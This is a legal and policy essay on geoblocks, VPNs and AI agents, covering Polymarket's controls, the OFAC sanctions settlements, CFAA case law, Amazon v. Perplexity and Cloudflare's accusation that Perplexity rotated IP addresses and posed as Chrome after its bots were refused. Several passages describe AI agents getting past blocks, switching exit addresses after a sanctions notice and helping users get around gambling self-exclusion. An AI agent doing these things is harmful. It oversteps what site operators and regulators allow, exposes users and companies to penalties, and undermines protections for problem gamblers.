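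Polymarket tightened its controls around this time. Gizmodo's *Polymarket Cracks Down on VPN Users as Legal Pressure Intensifies* reports that the company blocks known VPN addresses and asks some customers for identification, including those with unusually large positions. Its head of investigations told Reuters in August that Americans evading the block were not "a really prevalent issue". By late October, however, the CFTC was again investigating whether Polymarket had done enough to keep them out, in an inquiry that also covers how the American exchange signs up and protects customers. Regulators have meanwhile let the American business expand. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Says NFA Approved PM Derivatives as FCM* reports that the industry's self-regulatory body approved a Polymarket affiliate as a futures broker in November, though the affiliate still needed CFTC clearance.

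### Binance and its American customers

Critics accuse Polymarket of doing too little to keep Americans out. In a complaint announced in March 2023, the CFTC alleged that Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, had offered derivatives to Americans since July 2019 and had told employees and customers how to get around its own controls.

Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the CFTC's case against Binance cited a 2019 Binance guide that told readers they might want a VPN "to unlock sites that are restricted in your country". Changpeng Zhao, then Binance's chief executive, replied that no other company had better systems for identifying where its customers lived. He listed checks on nationality, IP address, mobile carrier, device, bank transfers and card numbers. Even if Binance had all these checks, its staff could still have helped valued customers avoid them, as alleged.

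A federal court approved a settlement of the case in December 2023. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court Enters Order Against Binance and Former CEO, Zhao* (2023), Binance had to give up $1.35 billion in fees and pay an equal penalty. Zhao had to pay $150 million, and Samuel Lim, the former chief compliance officer, had to pay $1.5 million for aiding and abetting the violations and for acting abroad to evade American law. The court found that senior managers had instructed American customers to evade the controls. Binance and Zhao consented to the order without admitting its findings, except for facts they had admitted in related cases, which included criminal charges and, for the company, sanctions violations.

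Zhao pleaded guilty to a money-laundering offence and received a four-month sentence. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, according to finanzen.net's *Selfmade-Milliardär*. The pardon concerned the criminal conviction, not the CFTC's civil case.

Binance was found to have let at least two prime brokers, firms that give other traders access to an exchange, open sub-accounts without identity checks on the people using them. American customers traded through those sub-accounts. A company that ran trading agents for thousands of users through its own account could create the same problem, because the exchange would have identified the company but would not know who or where its users were. Under the settlement, Binance must put every sub-account through its identity checks and close those that fail.

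### AI agents that trade

Prediction markets and crypto exchanges are easier for agents to use than casinos because programs can submit orders through an API, a software interface, instead of a web page. Polymarket has published open-source code for building AI trading agents. The code comes with a notice that the ban on traders from restricted countries also covers the API and agents developed by people in those countries.

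The main technical check doesn't establish where those people are. Polymarket advises developers to check a trader's eligibility before placing an order, using a tool that reads the IP address the request comes from. If an agent sends the request from a rented server, the tool checks the server's location instead of the trader's. An eligible trader would fail the check if their agent ran in Virginia, and a barred trader in Chicago would pass if their agent ran in Ireland.

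Polymarket also applies different restrictions to its website and its API:

| Type of restriction | On the website | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Places under American sanctions | No trading, and no closing of existing positions | The same |
| Close-only everywhere | Customers can close positions but not open them | The same |
| Close-only on the website | Customers can close positions but not open them | No restriction |

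Under a mid-2026 version of its *Geographic Restrictions*, Polymarket blocked the United States, Britain, Germany and France outright but restricted Japan only on the website. An agent in Japan could therefore have placed an order through the API that its user could not have placed on the website. Access through the API doesn't make the trade lawful in Japan.

Polymarket sets a stricter standard for "perps" (derivatives with no expiry date). Developers must block orders from users in the listed jurisdictions, not merely warn them, and must apply the same check to every route a user can take to open a position. To meet this standard, a developer has to find out where the user is, since checking its own server's address isn't enough.

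Polymarket accepts some machines in a blocked country if it has identified the trader. Its own servers are in Amazon's London region, although Britain was on the blocked list, and its documentation names Ireland as the nearest unrestricted region. Professional market makers and individuals trading their own money can apply to place machines in London after an identity check. Apps that trade on behalf of other people, whom Polymarket hasn't identified, aren't eligible.

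Other companies between the user and the market add their own bans. Kiyotaka, a trading interface that connects to markets such as Polymarket, monitors for VPNs and proxies. If it finds someone using one to trade from a restricted country, it may suspend the account, revoke trading rights or ban the user permanently.

### A bet placed from Dublin for a user in London

Suppose a woman in London asks an agent to put $200 on a candidate in a foreign election. The agent's server is in Dublin because its operator found server space there, and nobody meant to mask her location. The market accepts the Irish IP address. At 25 cents a contract, her $200 buys 800 contracts, which pay a total of $800 if the candidate wins.

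If the candidate she bet on loses, she loses her $200 and probably nobody checks where she lives. If the candidate wins, the company may ask for identification before it pays out. She would then have to reveal that she is in London or lie about what had been an accident. BeInCrypto's *Polymarket is Blocking VPN Access With KYC* warns that VPN users and large traders now face a higher risk of bans, frozen accounts and forced identity checks.

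This lopsided risk makes the bet worse than it looks. If the candidate has a 25% chance, the expected payout is 0.25 × $800 = $200, which makes the bet fair before fees. If the company refuses to pay a winner with probability *q* and also keeps the stake, the expected payout falls to $200 × (1 − *q*), so a 30% risk of refusal costs her $60 on average. If the company returns the stake and withholds only the profit, the same risk costs her $45 on average. An agent that compared the odds but ignored this risk would recommend a losing bet.

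Card Player, a poker magazine, reports that Gordon Vayo won nearly $700,000 in a PokerStars tournament in 2017. When he tried to withdraw the money, PokerStars froze his account and kept the winnings, saying he had used a VPN to play from the United States. Vayo sued, claiming that he lived in Canada part of the time but admitting that he had used a VPN from the United States. He dropped the suit in 2018, so no court decided whether PokerStars could keep the money.

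The user in London also gives up protections she might need even if she loses. A British regulator can do little for a customer of a foreign company without a British licence. If she has excluded herself from gambling through GAMSTOP, the national scheme, British-licensed sites must turn her away, but an offshore market doesn't check the list. According to Gizmodo, Spain's government recently had internet providers block Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, partly because the two sites lacked adequate protections for minors and people who had excluded themselves.

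Agents could weaken self-exclusion even without a foreign server. Someone who relapses normally has to find a site that will take the bet, open an account and deposit money, and may stop at any step. An agent could do all of this from one instruction. New Jersey forbids casinos to send gambling emails to players who have suspended their accounts, but the rule applies to casinos and would not stop a general-purpose agent from suggesting a bet.

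The market operator also takes a risk, as the fine in New Jersey shows. Its position is much worse if it knew about the customer, as in the Binance case. The company behind the agent can more easily defend using a server that happens to be in Dublin than one it chose because London was blocked. That defence weakens once the company learns that users in barred countries are trading through its agent.

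### Whether adults should choose for themselves

Many people object to these blocks because they think adults should be free to risk their own money. The rules can also seem arbitrary, since a person may be allowed to place a bet on one side of a state border but not on the other. Daniel Negreanu, a poker champion who commented on the Vayo case, asked why poker sites spend money policing VPNs when the American government makes no effort to do so. Strict checks also take some privacy from honest customers, and people whom a careful operator refuses may turn to a careless one.

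The argument has force for someone who bets a little for fun, but it is weaker for problem gamblers, even if one cares only about personal choice. Self-exclusion is a decision that adults make in advance because they expect to want something different later. An agent that helps them get around it overrides that decision.

A trader on a prediction market also puts other people's money at risk. Suppose someone with secret information buys 1,000 "yes" contracts at 8 cents each and the event happens. She pays $80 and collects $1,000, and the $920 profit comes from people who held the "no" side. The House committee cited a New York Times investigation that found suspicious bets by more than 80 Polymarket users, some placed hours before unannounced military operations against Iran.

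A location check alone would not have prevented such bets, because an insider can trade from a permitted country. Knowing customers' identities helps more, since investigators can then connect a trade with someone's job. According to Polymarket, even the offshore platform had enough information about Van Dyke's trades to refer the matter to the authorities.

Regulators also have reason to care who and where customers are because criminals can launder money through a market by trading with accounts they control. Licensing alone doesn't solve this. Polymarket's American exchange requires full identity checks, yet *WSJ: Polymarket Dropped a Laundering Control* (Tupikova, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a payment processor was rejecting more than 80% of the exchange's deposits as fraudulent in February. The compliance chief resigned after documenting the problem. These failures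 weaken the claim that licensed markets are clean, but they are a poor reason to send customers to markets with fewer checks.

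## Sanctions

Governments use sanctions to cut off foreign states, companies and people from trade and finance. Polymarket makes no exceptions for places under American sanctions. Many other companies are just as strict, because a penalty can be several times what the forbidden business was worth.

### What the rules forbid

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, enforces American sanctions. Some target listed people and companies, whose property Americans must freeze. Others ban nearly all trade with a territory, such as Iran, Cuba, North Korea or the Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine.

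OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with Exodus, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, includes two of the Iran rules. The first bars anyone from supplying goods, technology or services to Iran from the United States, and bars Americans from doing so from anywhere else. The second bars anyone from carrying out a transaction that evades the sanctions or causes a violation of them. A foreign company with no office in the United States could therefore break American law by serving a customer in Tehran from a rented browser in Virginia.

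Civil liability under these rules is generally strict, so a company can owe a penalty even if it didn't know it was serving someone in Iran. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. JD Supra's *New OFAC Guidance Raises the Stakes for Crypto Industry* points out that strict liability may matter most to technology companies, because sanctioned people can use their products if the controls are weak. The rules can also reach companies outside the United States, according to Steptoe's *OFAC Issues Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry*.

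The EU is more forgiving of ignorance. Its main Russia regulation excuses people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it. Article 12 forbids anyone to take part "knowingly and intentionally" in activities whose object or effect is to circumvent the sanctions. In *Afrasiabi* (2011), a case about a furnace sent to Iran, the EU's Court of Justice held that such wording also covers people who realise that their actions may have this effect and accept the possibility. The EU added this interpretation to Article 12 in 2024. A developer that knew its agents sometimes got round sanctions blocks, and did nothing to stop them, might therefore count as acting knowingly and intentionally.

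EU sanctions often depend on factors other than where a connection comes from. For example, EU companies may not provide crypto wallets to Russian nationals, but may serve a Russian with a Portuguese residence permit. The sanction ordinary Europeans are most likely to encounter as a geoblock is the ban on broadcasting RT, the Russian state channel. The ban applies to operators that broadcast RT or help to broadcast it, not to viewers. It is unclear whether a company is helping to broadcast RT if its AI agent fetches RT's pages for users in Berlin.

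British law has elements of both systems. Its ban on circumvention covers only people who act intentionally and knowingly, but since June 2022 the British Treasury's sanctions office has been able to fine people for breaching financial sanctions without proving that they knew or suspected anything.

### How OFAC came to expect companies to use IP addresses

Between 2020 and 2025, OFAC settled with five cryptocurrency companies that had information about where their customers were and failed to act on it.

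| Company | Settlement | Location data it held | Failure OFAC found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo (2020) | $98,830 | IP addresses from logins | Used them for security but not for sanctions checks |
| BitPay (2021) | $507,375 | Some buyers' addresses and phone numbers, and IP addresses from November 2017 | Screened merchants but not their buyers' locations |
| Kraken (2022) | $362,158.70, plus $100,000 to spend on controls | IP addresses at sign-up and during later use | Applied its location controls only at sign-up |
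| Binance (2023) | $968,618,825 | Phone numbers, identity documents and IP addresses | Knowingly let Americans trade with people in sanctioned places |
| Exodus (2025) | $3,103,360 | Users' own statements that they were in Iran | Gave them support, including advice to use VPNs |

BitGo, which runs online wallets, logged IP addresses to protect its customers' accounts. OFAC (2020) concluded that those addresses also gave the company reason to know that some customers were in sanctioned places. From April 2018, BitGo asked new customers which country they were in but generally did not verify their answers. The 183 transfers at issue were worth $9,127.79 in total, less than a tenth of what BitGo agreed to pay to settle the case.

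BitPay lets merchants accept cryptocurrency. Although the people in sanctioned places were customers of those merchants, not of BitPay, OFAC (2021) expected BitPay to screen them because it sometimes received their names and addresses with the transaction. A company that supplies agents to other businesses could be in a similar position if it receives data about the agents' users.

Later in 2021, OFAC published guidance for the virtual currency industry that addressed location masking. According to Cooley's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Virtual Currency Industry* (2021), it suggested screening for known VPN addresses and for improbable logins, such as one from the United States followed shortly by one from Japan. A customer who logs in from Tokyo shortly after her cloud agent logs in from Virginia would produce the same pattern without hiding anything, and an exchange that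 follows the guidance might lock her out.

Kraken checked customers' IP addresses when they opened accounts. Some customers who had signed up outside Iran later appeared to trade from there, making 826 transactions worth about $1.7 million. OFAC (2022) faulted the company for not continuing the checks after sign-up. The penalty was small compared with the sum traded, partly because Kraken had reported the problem itself.

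Binance's conduct was much worse, as the CFTC's separate case also suggests. OFAC (2023) found that senior managers knew the exchange had customers in Iran and other sanctioned places and was matching their trades with those of Americans. Binance let people trade from an IP address in a sanctioned country if they had submitted identity documents from elsewhere. When managers were planning a notice for blocked American visitors, the chief executive wanted it to suggest using a VPN "without explicitly stating it". Most of the settlement, $898.6 million, overlapped with what Binance paid the Justice Department.

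Binance's software matched orders by price and time alone. OFAC warned that companies are responsible for the technologies they employ, so they cannot defend forbidden transactions by saying that an algorithm or other "autonomous" system carried them out. OFAC was writing about a simple matching rule, but its reasoning applies at least as well to an AI agent.

### The support staff who suggested a VPN

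The Exodus case is the closest human precedent for an AI assistant that helps a user mask their location. Exodus, a Nebraska company, offers a free wallet program. It doesn't hold customers' assets or process their trades, but at the time it earned a fee each time a customer traded through an outside exchange linked to the wallet. On 254 occasions between October 2017 and January 2019, its support staff, mostly independent contractors, helped users who said they were in Iran. Exodus's terms of use barred those users, but the company had not adequately trained its staff about the ban.

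In spring 2018, one of the exchanges began blocking Iranian IP addresses, and Iranian users wrote to Exodus for help. By mid-May, Exodus's chief executive had explained that the exchange was probably complying with American sanctions. According to OFAC (2025), Exodus staff then told Iranian users on 12 occasions that sanctions or American law were the reason for such blocks, but still recommended VPNs.

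On 20 May a representative apologised to a user for the new restriction and mentioned that a few other Iranian customers could still trade by using a VPN. On 24 May another user asked about VPNs. A staff member said that the wallet just forwarded the user's IP address, so the exchange probably wouldn't detect that someone using a VPN was in Iran. Neither employee operated a VPN for a user.

OFAC classed those 12 occasions as egregious and the other 242 as ordinary violations. The starting penalty for each egregious one was the legal maximum of $377,700. For each of the others it was $1,000, the lowest amount in OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*:

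12 × $377,700 + 242 × $1,000 = $4,774,400

The 12 occasions account for about 95% of this total. OFAC then reduced the total by 35%, taking into account Exodus's cooperation, its small size at the time and the millions of dollars it had since spent on compliance. Exodus can spend $630,000 of the settlement on further controls. It did not admit to any violation.

Exodus routinely recommended VPNs to customers everywhere for privacy and security, and it advised some Iranians to use them to get around their own government's internet restrictions. OFAC classed as egregious only the cases where staff knew why an exchange was refusing Iranians and suggested a way around the refusal. A chatbot that tells a user in Tehran that sanctions are the reason for a block and then recommends a Turkish server therefore resembles those cases more closely than one that explains what a VPN does. An agent that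 changes its own exit address goes further than Exodus's staff did, because it carries out the workaround itself instead of suggesting it.

### When helping someone past a block is lawful

OFAC can permit otherwise forbidden dealings through a general licence, which anyone who meets its conditions can use without applying. Since 2010, one such licence has allowed services that help people in Iran communicate online. The version in OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) covers messaging, social media, web browsing, video calls and automated translation, as well as cloud services that support them. The U.S. Treasury (2022) confirmed that an earlier version also covered VPN software and anti-censorship tools.

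Under the licence, a company may not knowingly provide these services to the Iranian government unless they are free and available to the public. It also may not knowingly provide them to anyone else whose property is frozen under the Iran sanctions. It may not host websites for businesses in Iran.

A US sanctions licence allows an American company to give a student in Tehran a VPN so that she can read a news site that the Iranian government blocks, but it doesn't cover her using the same VPN to trade on an American crypto exchange. An agent that opened and translated the news site for her would have a good claim to the licence, which lists both browsing and translation, but an agent that traded for her would not.

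The licence doesn't oblige anyone to serve Iranians, and strict liability gives companies a reason to turn all of them away. The student may therefore be blocked from a messaging service that American law allows her to use. If an agent masked her location to reach the service, it might break the service's terms without anyone breaching the sanctions.

The United States tightened its sanctions on Iran in 2026. OFAC suspended five general licences on 24 August, on matters such as academic exchanges and family remittances, and several more on 8 September, on aviation and shipping. It did not suspend the communications licence, according to its *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026). But a company must apply for its own licence to do anything the general licences don't cover, and OFAC announced in *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations*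 (2026) that it would now presume against granting one, with narrow exceptions such as risk to life.

Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026) explains that the United States can now also sanction foreign companies that do significant business with Iran's technology or digital-asset sectors, even if that business has no US connection.

### Who could be liable for an agent

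A user in Tehran might ask a cloud agent in Virginia to open an account at an American exchange. She would appear to be in the United States, even though nobody had tried to hide her location. The exchange could still be liable for serving her, but OFAC would have little reason to call it careless unless her documents or phone number pointed to Iran. Restoring her true location would let the exchange's block work as intended.

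The company running the agent probably knows more about the user's location than the exchange does. It may have the user's own IP address, phone number and payment details, the kinds of data that BitGo and BitPay failed to use. If the company is American or runs the browser in the United States, providing the agent to the user may itself be a forbidden export unless a licence covers it, even if the agent never masks its location. If the agent meets a sanctions block and then switches to an exit server in another country, the rule against evasion may also apply.

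A developer that only supplies the model to another business is less directly involved in the transaction, but American rules also forbid Americans to facilitate a foreign company's dealings with Iran that would be illegal for an American. Whether supplying a general-purpose model counts as facilitation would probably depend on what the developer knew about the foreign company's customers.

In the five crypto cases, OFAC acted against the companies, not their customers, but it does pursue individuals. In September 2026 one person agreed to pay $1,427,230, partly for consulting work for an Iranian software company. An American who used an AI agent with a masked location to buy from a sanctioned seller would personally risk a penalty. The user in Tehran faces less risk from OFAC in practice, though an exchange that discovered her location might freeze her account.

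None of the five cases involved an AI agent, and all of them settled, so no court tested OFAC's reasoning. OFAC's warning about "autonomous" systems suggests that a company couldn't excuse itself by showing that the model chose a foreign VPN or proxy server on its own. But it doesn't settle which company employs the agent when one business trains the model, another deploys it and a third rents out the browser.

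It is also uncertain whose knowledge would count. Exodus's staff understood why the exchange had refused their users, but an agent might receive a page that cites sanctions and then change its exit address without any employee reading the page. The company could argue that it knew nothing, while OFAC could reply that it was reckless to let agents run without checking how they respond to such pages. By the figures in the Exodus case, the answer could raise the starting penalty for each occasion from $1,000 to $377,700.

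## When getting round a block is itself unlawful

Gambling law, sanctions and territorial copyright restrict what people may obtain or supply, and someone can break these rules without meeting any block. Getting past a block can be a separate legal wrong. For example, a German newspaper might let anyone in Germany read its articles for free but turn away foreign visitors because it sells no advertising abroad. If a reader in Chicago has an agent open an article through a German exit address, no law bars her from having the article, so only the way she got access could be unlawful.

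Copyright law has its own ban on circumvention, but contract law and computer-access law can apply to a block regardless of what it protects. A few governments also restrict VPNs themselves.

### When a website's terms bind a visitor

Terms of service are a contract, so they bind only people who have agreed to them. American courts readily enforce terms that a customer accepted by ticking a box next to a clear notice. They are more sceptical when a site merely links to its terms and treats every visitor as having agreed. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to hold a customer to terms linked this way, even though the link was close to the buttons he had to press.

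Visitors who actually know the terms are in a weaker position. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company queried a database every day and received the conditions of use with each answer. Another appeals court held that the company had accepted the conditions by continuing to query the database.

The reader in Chicago has probably agreed to nothing, because she has no account and has never opened the newspaper's terms. A YouTube subscriber who gives a false country, however, is breaking a contract she accepted when she signed up. The scope of the terms also matters. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge found that Facebook's terms did not stop a company from collecting public data while logged out (cited in Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, 2026).

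An agent can probably accept terms for its user. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a contract can be valid even if programs made it and nobody reviewed the terms, though the drafters had much simpler software in mind. If an agent ticks a box to open an account, its user may be bound by a term she has never read that forbids her to disguise her location.

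Breach of contract is not a crime, and damages normally cover only what the site lost. A visitor who would never have paid may have caused no loss, so most sites just close the account. Companies that break terms on a large scale can face much bigger claims.

### Changing address after a ban

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or goes beyond the access they have. It carries criminal penalties and lets a computer's owner sue, usually only if the loss is at least $5,000 within a year. The Act does not define authorization, so courts have had to decide whether getting past an IP block is hacking.

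The closest case to a geoblock is *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013). 3Taps copied and republished classified ads that anyone could read on Craigslist. Craigslist sent 3Taps a letter withdrawing permission to use the site and blocked its IP addresses, but 3Taps kept copying ads through other addresses and proxies. A federal court in California refused to dismiss the hacking claim, reasoning that a public site can still withdraw permission from one visitor. The judge rejected the concern that ordinary people would break the law by accident, since they don't use proxies to get round a ban they were told about in a personal letter. In 2015, 3Taps agreed to pay $1 million to settle.

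The reader in Chicago has had no letter. The newspaper refuses everyone outside Germany and has never heard of her.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power ran a site that brought together people's contacts from several social networks, and with users' consent it sent promotional messages through their Facebook accounts. Facebook told Power in writing to stop and blocked its IP address, and Power switched to others. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' consent was arguably enough to authorise Power's access until Facebook's letter arrived, but not afterwards. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box but still needs the bank's permission to enter the building.

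A footnote in the judgment is more useful for regional blocks than the main holding. The court wrote that bypassing an IP block, without more, would not be unauthorised use, because the visitor may not realise that the owner has withdrawn permission, or may think the block was meant for someone else who shares the address. This reasoning fits a block that gives no explanation better than one where the agent receives a page stating that the site is closed to visitors from the user's country, although even that page is a notice to the public and not to the user personally. The court also held that breaking a site's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA.

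### Public pages and closed gates

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers people who enter files or databases that are closed to them, not people who misuse ones that are open to them. The Court described this as a question of whether the gates are up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can serve as a gate or whether the gate must be a technical barrier. A geoblock is a technical barrier, so it could qualify on either view, even if it is easy to get past.

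In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter and blocked it in 2017, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage in 2019, and again in 2022 after reconsidering the case in light of *Van Buren*. It concluded that visiting pages anyone can open without a password is probably not access "without authorization", even after such a letter. *3Taps* therefore has little force left in the western states.

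hiQ still lost in the end. The trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the case finished in a judgment for LinkedIn with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

Under these cases, the reader in Chicago probably hasn't hacked the newspaper. The article needs no password, nobody warned her personally, and changing her IP address isn't enough on its own to count as hacking. Some doubt remains because none of the four cases concerned a country block. LinkedIn's public profiles were open to the whole world, and the newspaper could argue that a page open only to readers in Germany is behind a gate.

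The answer could change if she had an account. If a shop closed the account and told her in writing not to return, and her agent then logged in under another name from a new IP address, the facts would look much more like *Power Ventures*.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2026 the Ninth Circuit had to apply these cases to an AI agent, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Users wanted the assistant to work on Amazon's store, but Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not allowed there. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), sent on 31 October, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon sued a few days later.

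Comet's disguise was to send websites the same identifying line of text as Chrome, so Amazon could not use that text to pick out the agent. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that websites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, and that browsers imitate one another to avoid this. Chrome's own text, for example, includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari". This makes Comet's choice less unusual, but it doesn't explain why Perplexity kept the text after Amazon asked it to identify the agent.

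In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent off Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, according to Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*. Her reasoning closely followed *Power Ventures*. The order was on hold during the appeal.

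The Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August. Comet gets its instructions from Perplexity's servers but contacts Amazon from the user's computer. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and held that it was the user who accessed Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for using an AI browser. They distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court there had simply assumed that Power itself had accessed Facebook.

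The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the court wrote, and a footnote preserved Amazon's right to control access through its terms. Ropes & Gray warn that the result may differ for a system whose servers contact a website directly. Most cloud browsers work this way. The choice of where to run an agent's browser therefore affects its apparent location and may also determine whether the user or the company has accessed the site.

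VPNs for agents fall in between, since the request starts on the user's laptop but reaches the site from the VPN company's server. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) includes comments by Eric Goldman, a law professor, who draws a comparison with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets. The facts are rather unclear, but as Goldman understands them, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. A company that supplies both the agent and a changing set of addresses looks more like RMG than Perplexity did in the August ruling.

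Goldman also asks where the ruling leaves users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon could in principle sue them instead.

The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had just begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, and was showing Muse's users a notice. Customers who carry on after reading it can hardly claim they didn't know about the ban, since it says: "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use."

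In the latest ruling, the judge dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. Amazon still has to prove the surviving claims. At a hearing in November, the judge had indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might also be viable, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*. The argument that a tool cannot access a computer wouldn't cover employees, because they are people.

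### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

A dispute between Perplexity and Cloudflare in August 2025 was more directly about changing IP addresses. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their sites after they had blocked its declared bots. Some had used firewall rules to block them as well as robots.txt, a file in which site owners ask automated visitors to keep out of some or all of their pages.

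To test whether Perplexity was getting round blocks, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and gave them a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots. It then asked Perplexity about the domains and received detailed answers. By Cloudflare's account, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bot, further requests came from a browser identified as Chrome on a Mac, using changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million of these requests a day. ChatGPT stopped when it met the same restrictions. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

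Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused crawlers, which copy pages in bulk for later use, with assistants, which open a page when a user asks about it. It also said most of the traffic came from other customers of Browserbase, the cloud-browser company, and that its own share was under 45,000 requests a day. That would be at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's count. A spokesman dismissed the post as a sales pitch and denied that Cloudflare's screenshots showed any access to content.

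Cloudflare does sell protection against bots, and the month before it had launched a scheme for charging AI crawlers. Perplexity may well be right about the count, since requests from a shared cloud browser are hard to attribute. But the test on new domains is harder for Perplexity to explain, because its service could not have described pages that nothing had fetched. Perplexity's distinction between crawlers and assistants is reasonable, but it doesn't justify switching addresses once a site has refused the assistant as well.

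Cloudflare accused Perplexity of switching networks to get around blocks on its bots, but not of faking its country. The same technique can get around a geoblock, and a site operator who sees a request arrive from a new network after a refusal can't tell which kind of block the sender was avoiding.

Companies that sell this kind of access may be liable too. Reddit has sued several companies, including Oxylabs, that it accuses of scraping its data for Perplexity, mainly under copyright law's anti-circumvention rules. In December 2026 a federal judge in New York largely refused to dismiss the claims against Oxylabs. According to *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (Koenig, 2026), the judge did not accept that offering its services for legitimate purposes as well, or being based in Lithuania, was a reason to excuse the company.

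### Whether scraping cases fit agents

Pattison and colleagues argue that courts shouldn't simply extend the rules on scraping to agents. A scraper typically copies pages on a scale no human visitor could match, for the benefit of the company that runs it. An agent can be limited to what its user could do and is entitled to do. They also think most bots that ignored site owners' wishes did more harm than good, whereas agents could save people time and give them some of the help that only the wealthy can now afford.

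One proposal is that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. The agent would have to identify itself and show that a user had authorized it. The site could restrict the agent only to prevent concrete harm, such as fraud or excessive load, and only by the least restrictive means.

The proposal would help the woman in Berlin if a German shop refused her cloud agent for appearing to be in Virginia, since she could have used the shop herself. It would not help a user in Chicago who wants YouTube's Indian price, because the agent would face the same limits as its user. The proposal therefore gives much stronger support for restoring a user's real location than for masking it.

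One step in the argument is doubtful, because services can stop customers from lending their accounts to other people, and it isn't obvious why they can't also exclude agents. Pattison and colleagues reply that another person might get something they would otherwise have had to pay for, while an AI agent gains nothing for itself. But the company selling the agent, which is the one Amazon sued, does gain.

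A more practical objection is the load that agents put on websites. Platforms told researchers that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. A site owner can sue over this for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a crawler that accounted for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. California's Supreme Court later restricted such claims in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), rejecting one over unwanted emails that had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers. An agent that opens one page through a foreign proxy would rarely have either effect.

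### Where the law restricts VPNs

Using a VPN is lawful in most countries. China is the best-known exception. Its rules require international internet traffic to pass through state-approved channels. Businesses can lease approved lines for internal use, but selling an unlicensed VPN is a crime. In 2017, a court in Guangxi sentenced one seller to five and a half years in prison. Police punish ordinary users less often, usually with a warning or a small fine. But in a case reported in 2023, police in Chengde confiscated more than 1 million yuan from a programmer who had used a VPN to work for a foreign company, treating his earnings as illegal income.

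These rules are hard to apply to cloud agents. A user in Shanghai could use an ordinary connection to ask an agent abroad to open a site that the national firewall blocks. The user would reach the site without running a VPN, but the authorities might still treat the agent as an unapproved channel.

Russia has concentrated on VPN companies, which since 2017 have had to block the websites that the state bans or be blocked themselves. When new penalties took effect in September 2025, using a VPN was still not an offence in itself, but companies could be fined up to 500,000 roubles for advertising one. People who deliberately search for material on the official list of extremist content, with or without a VPN, can be fined 3,000 to 5,000 roubles. Because the search must be deliberate, the rule should not catch a user whose agent comes across such material unasked, though it would be unwise to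 rely on this.

US legislators have turned their attention to VPNs because people use them to avoid age checks on pornography sites. Utah's Senate Bill 73, which took effect in May 2026, counts visitors as being in Utah if they are physically there, even if a VPN or proxy makes them appear to be elsewhere. It also bans the sites it covers from encouraging or helping people to use a VPN to avoid the check. The law puts these duties on websites and does not make it an offence for an adult to use a VPN.

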